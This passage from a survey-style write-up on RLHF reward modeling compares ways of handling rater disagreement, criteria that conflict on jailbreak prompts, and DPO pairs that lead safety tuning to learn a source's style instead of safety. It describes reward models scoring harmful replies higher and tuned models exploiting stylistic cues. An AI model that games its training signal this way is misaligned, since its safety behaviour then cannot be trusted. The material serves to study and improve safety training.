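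| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% |

Vote shares did better in three of the four tests, but the loss in the fourth was larger than any of the gains, and the two averages are almost identical at about 67.8%. Vote shares also gave more accurate probabilities, as measured by squared error, in the same three tests. Keeping disagreement did not reliably help the reward models choose the better response in unfamiliar data, although it apparently made training against them more stable.

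Theory gives one reason to want variety in the data. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that a bound on an RLHF policy's generalization error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so four times as much data would halve the bound. The proof assumes a linear reward model and data that cover the relevant features well enough. Coverage requires variety because, as in the candidate-set experiments, a reward model can't learn how much raters value a feature if the candidates never differ in it. The bound applies to new examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover a model trained on Reddit posts and tested on news.

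### Harmful requests and conflicting criteria

A helpful reply to a harmful request is often the wrong reply, so judging replies by different criteria can create conflicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this with HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Pooling these judgments produces the Borda-style compromise described earlier, and a harmful reply may rank above a refusal because it is much more helpful.

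The researchers took a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, paired a safe reply with a harmful one for each prompt, and recorded how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts. For the last two rows of the table, they trained the reward model to predict a distribution of scores.

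| Training data and scoring rule | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, 1st percentile of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers also used it cautiously. For example, a refusal might have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the harmful reply averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 2 because the two criteria conflict. The harmful reply has the higher average, but its 1st percentile is −4.15, compared with −1.16 for the refusal, so ranking by the 1st percentile favors the refusal.

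In this case, the judgments used different criteria, and the benefit came from recognizing a conflict that doesn't show in a single score. HH-RLHF keeps the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments in separate subsets, so a developer could instead train a reward model on each and give harmlessness priority. Predicting a distribution is useful mainly when the data don't record which criterion each judgment used.

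Siththaranjan and colleagues tested which existing reply each reward model scored higher. They did not train a chat model on these rewards, so the drop from 25.1% to 13.4% does not measure a drop in harmful answers. The same caution would penalize a political answer or a metaphor that divided people harmlessly.

### When the preferred reply comes from another model

Varied candidate replies can weaken safety training if the differences between them reveal which one is preferred. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared several ways to build DPO pairs for six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. GPT-4o rated each tuned model's replies to 100 harmful requests, and replies with the worst possible rating counted as failures. The table averages the published failure rates over the six models.

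| Source of the preferred and rejected replies | Failures |
|---|---|
| The model being tuned, ranked by a reward model | 14% |
| A pool of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% |
| The original dataset, ranked by people | 26% |
| A pool of 6 models, ranked by a reward model | 28% |
| GPT-4o preferred, the tuned model rejected | 54% |
| A larger open model preferred, the tuned model rejected | 55% |
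| The original dataset's preferred reply, the tuned model's rejected | 57% |

Failure rates were highest when the preferred and rejected replies always came from different sources. Wang and colleagues argue that the tuned model then learns to recognize the source without learning what makes a reply safe.

DPO's training loss shows how this could happen. The loss for a pair is −ln σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m is β times the margin, relative to the reference model, by which the model favours the preferred reply. The strength of the update is proportional to 1 − σ(m). If every preferred reply has GPT-4o's style, the model can increase m on every pair by making that style more likely. Once m reaches 5, the loss is only 0.007 and the update is less than 1% of its maximum strength, so training does little more to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. When both replies come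 from the same model, their styles largely cancel, so differences in safety have more influence.

The training data fit this account. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's replies from the tuned models' almost perfectly, and the loss on those pairs fell nearly to zero within the first few training steps. When both replies in a pair came from the same model, they overlapped much more, and the loss fell gradually. Across the datasets, failures were least common when the preferred and rejected replies were moderately easy to separate. If the replies were too similar, the pairs probably contained too little information about safety.

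Wang and colleagues did not identify the cue. In one setup, the failure rate was 51%. It was 49% when they matched the average length of the two replies, 60% when they removed formatting differences, and 53% when they matched the replies for relevance. A stronger test would be to rewrite GPT-4o's replies in the tuned model's style while keeping their content.

The worst results also have another possible explanation. The researchers used a reward model to choose the better reply with the pools and the tuned model's own replies, but with direct pairing they assumed the outside reply was better. Some of those pairs may therefore have rewarded a less safe reply.

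The number of sources doesn't account for the pattern, since the pool of 11 models produced fewer failures than the pool of 6. The comparison between the larger pool and the tuned model's own replies depends on the measure. A cruder test that looks for standard refusal phrases gives 36% failures for the pool of 11 and 54% for the tuned model's own replies, averaged over the six models. Direct pairing does worst on both measures.

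The variety did not clearly improve general ability either, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that it did. Average scores on five standard benchmarks barely differed between methods.

In the earlier candidate-set experiments, four replies that one model wrote together, when told to express diverse values, were better for teaching values than replies from 21 models. This method may also avoid the style problem, because the replies differ in content but come from the same model. It would be worth testing on harmful requests, where some of the candidates would have to be unsafe.

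### Errors to remove or views to keep

The kinds of variety that helped were pretraining ensemble members differently and, under PPO, using vote shares instead of majority labels. Mixing criteria reduced harmful replies only in comparison with using helpfulness ratings alone, and it worked better when the developer modeled the conflict between criteria and scored responses cautiously. A larger rater pool hurt the single-encoder reward model in the control experiments. Taking preferred and rejected replies from different sources hurt safety training.

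The right way to treat disagreement among raters depends on its cause. Suppose 40% of raters consistently choose the glacier over the river. If they are making mistakes, discounting their votes, as RE-PO does, is appropriate. If the glacier might seriously harm someone, using a low percentile is a sensible precaution. But if these raters simply like glaciers, both methods can suppress a good answer. Separate reward models, such as the calibrated collection that Halpern and colleagues propose, could preserve the glacier then. However, Halpern and colleagues did not test whether the resulting language models withstand strong optimization, unfamiliar inputs or harmful requests.
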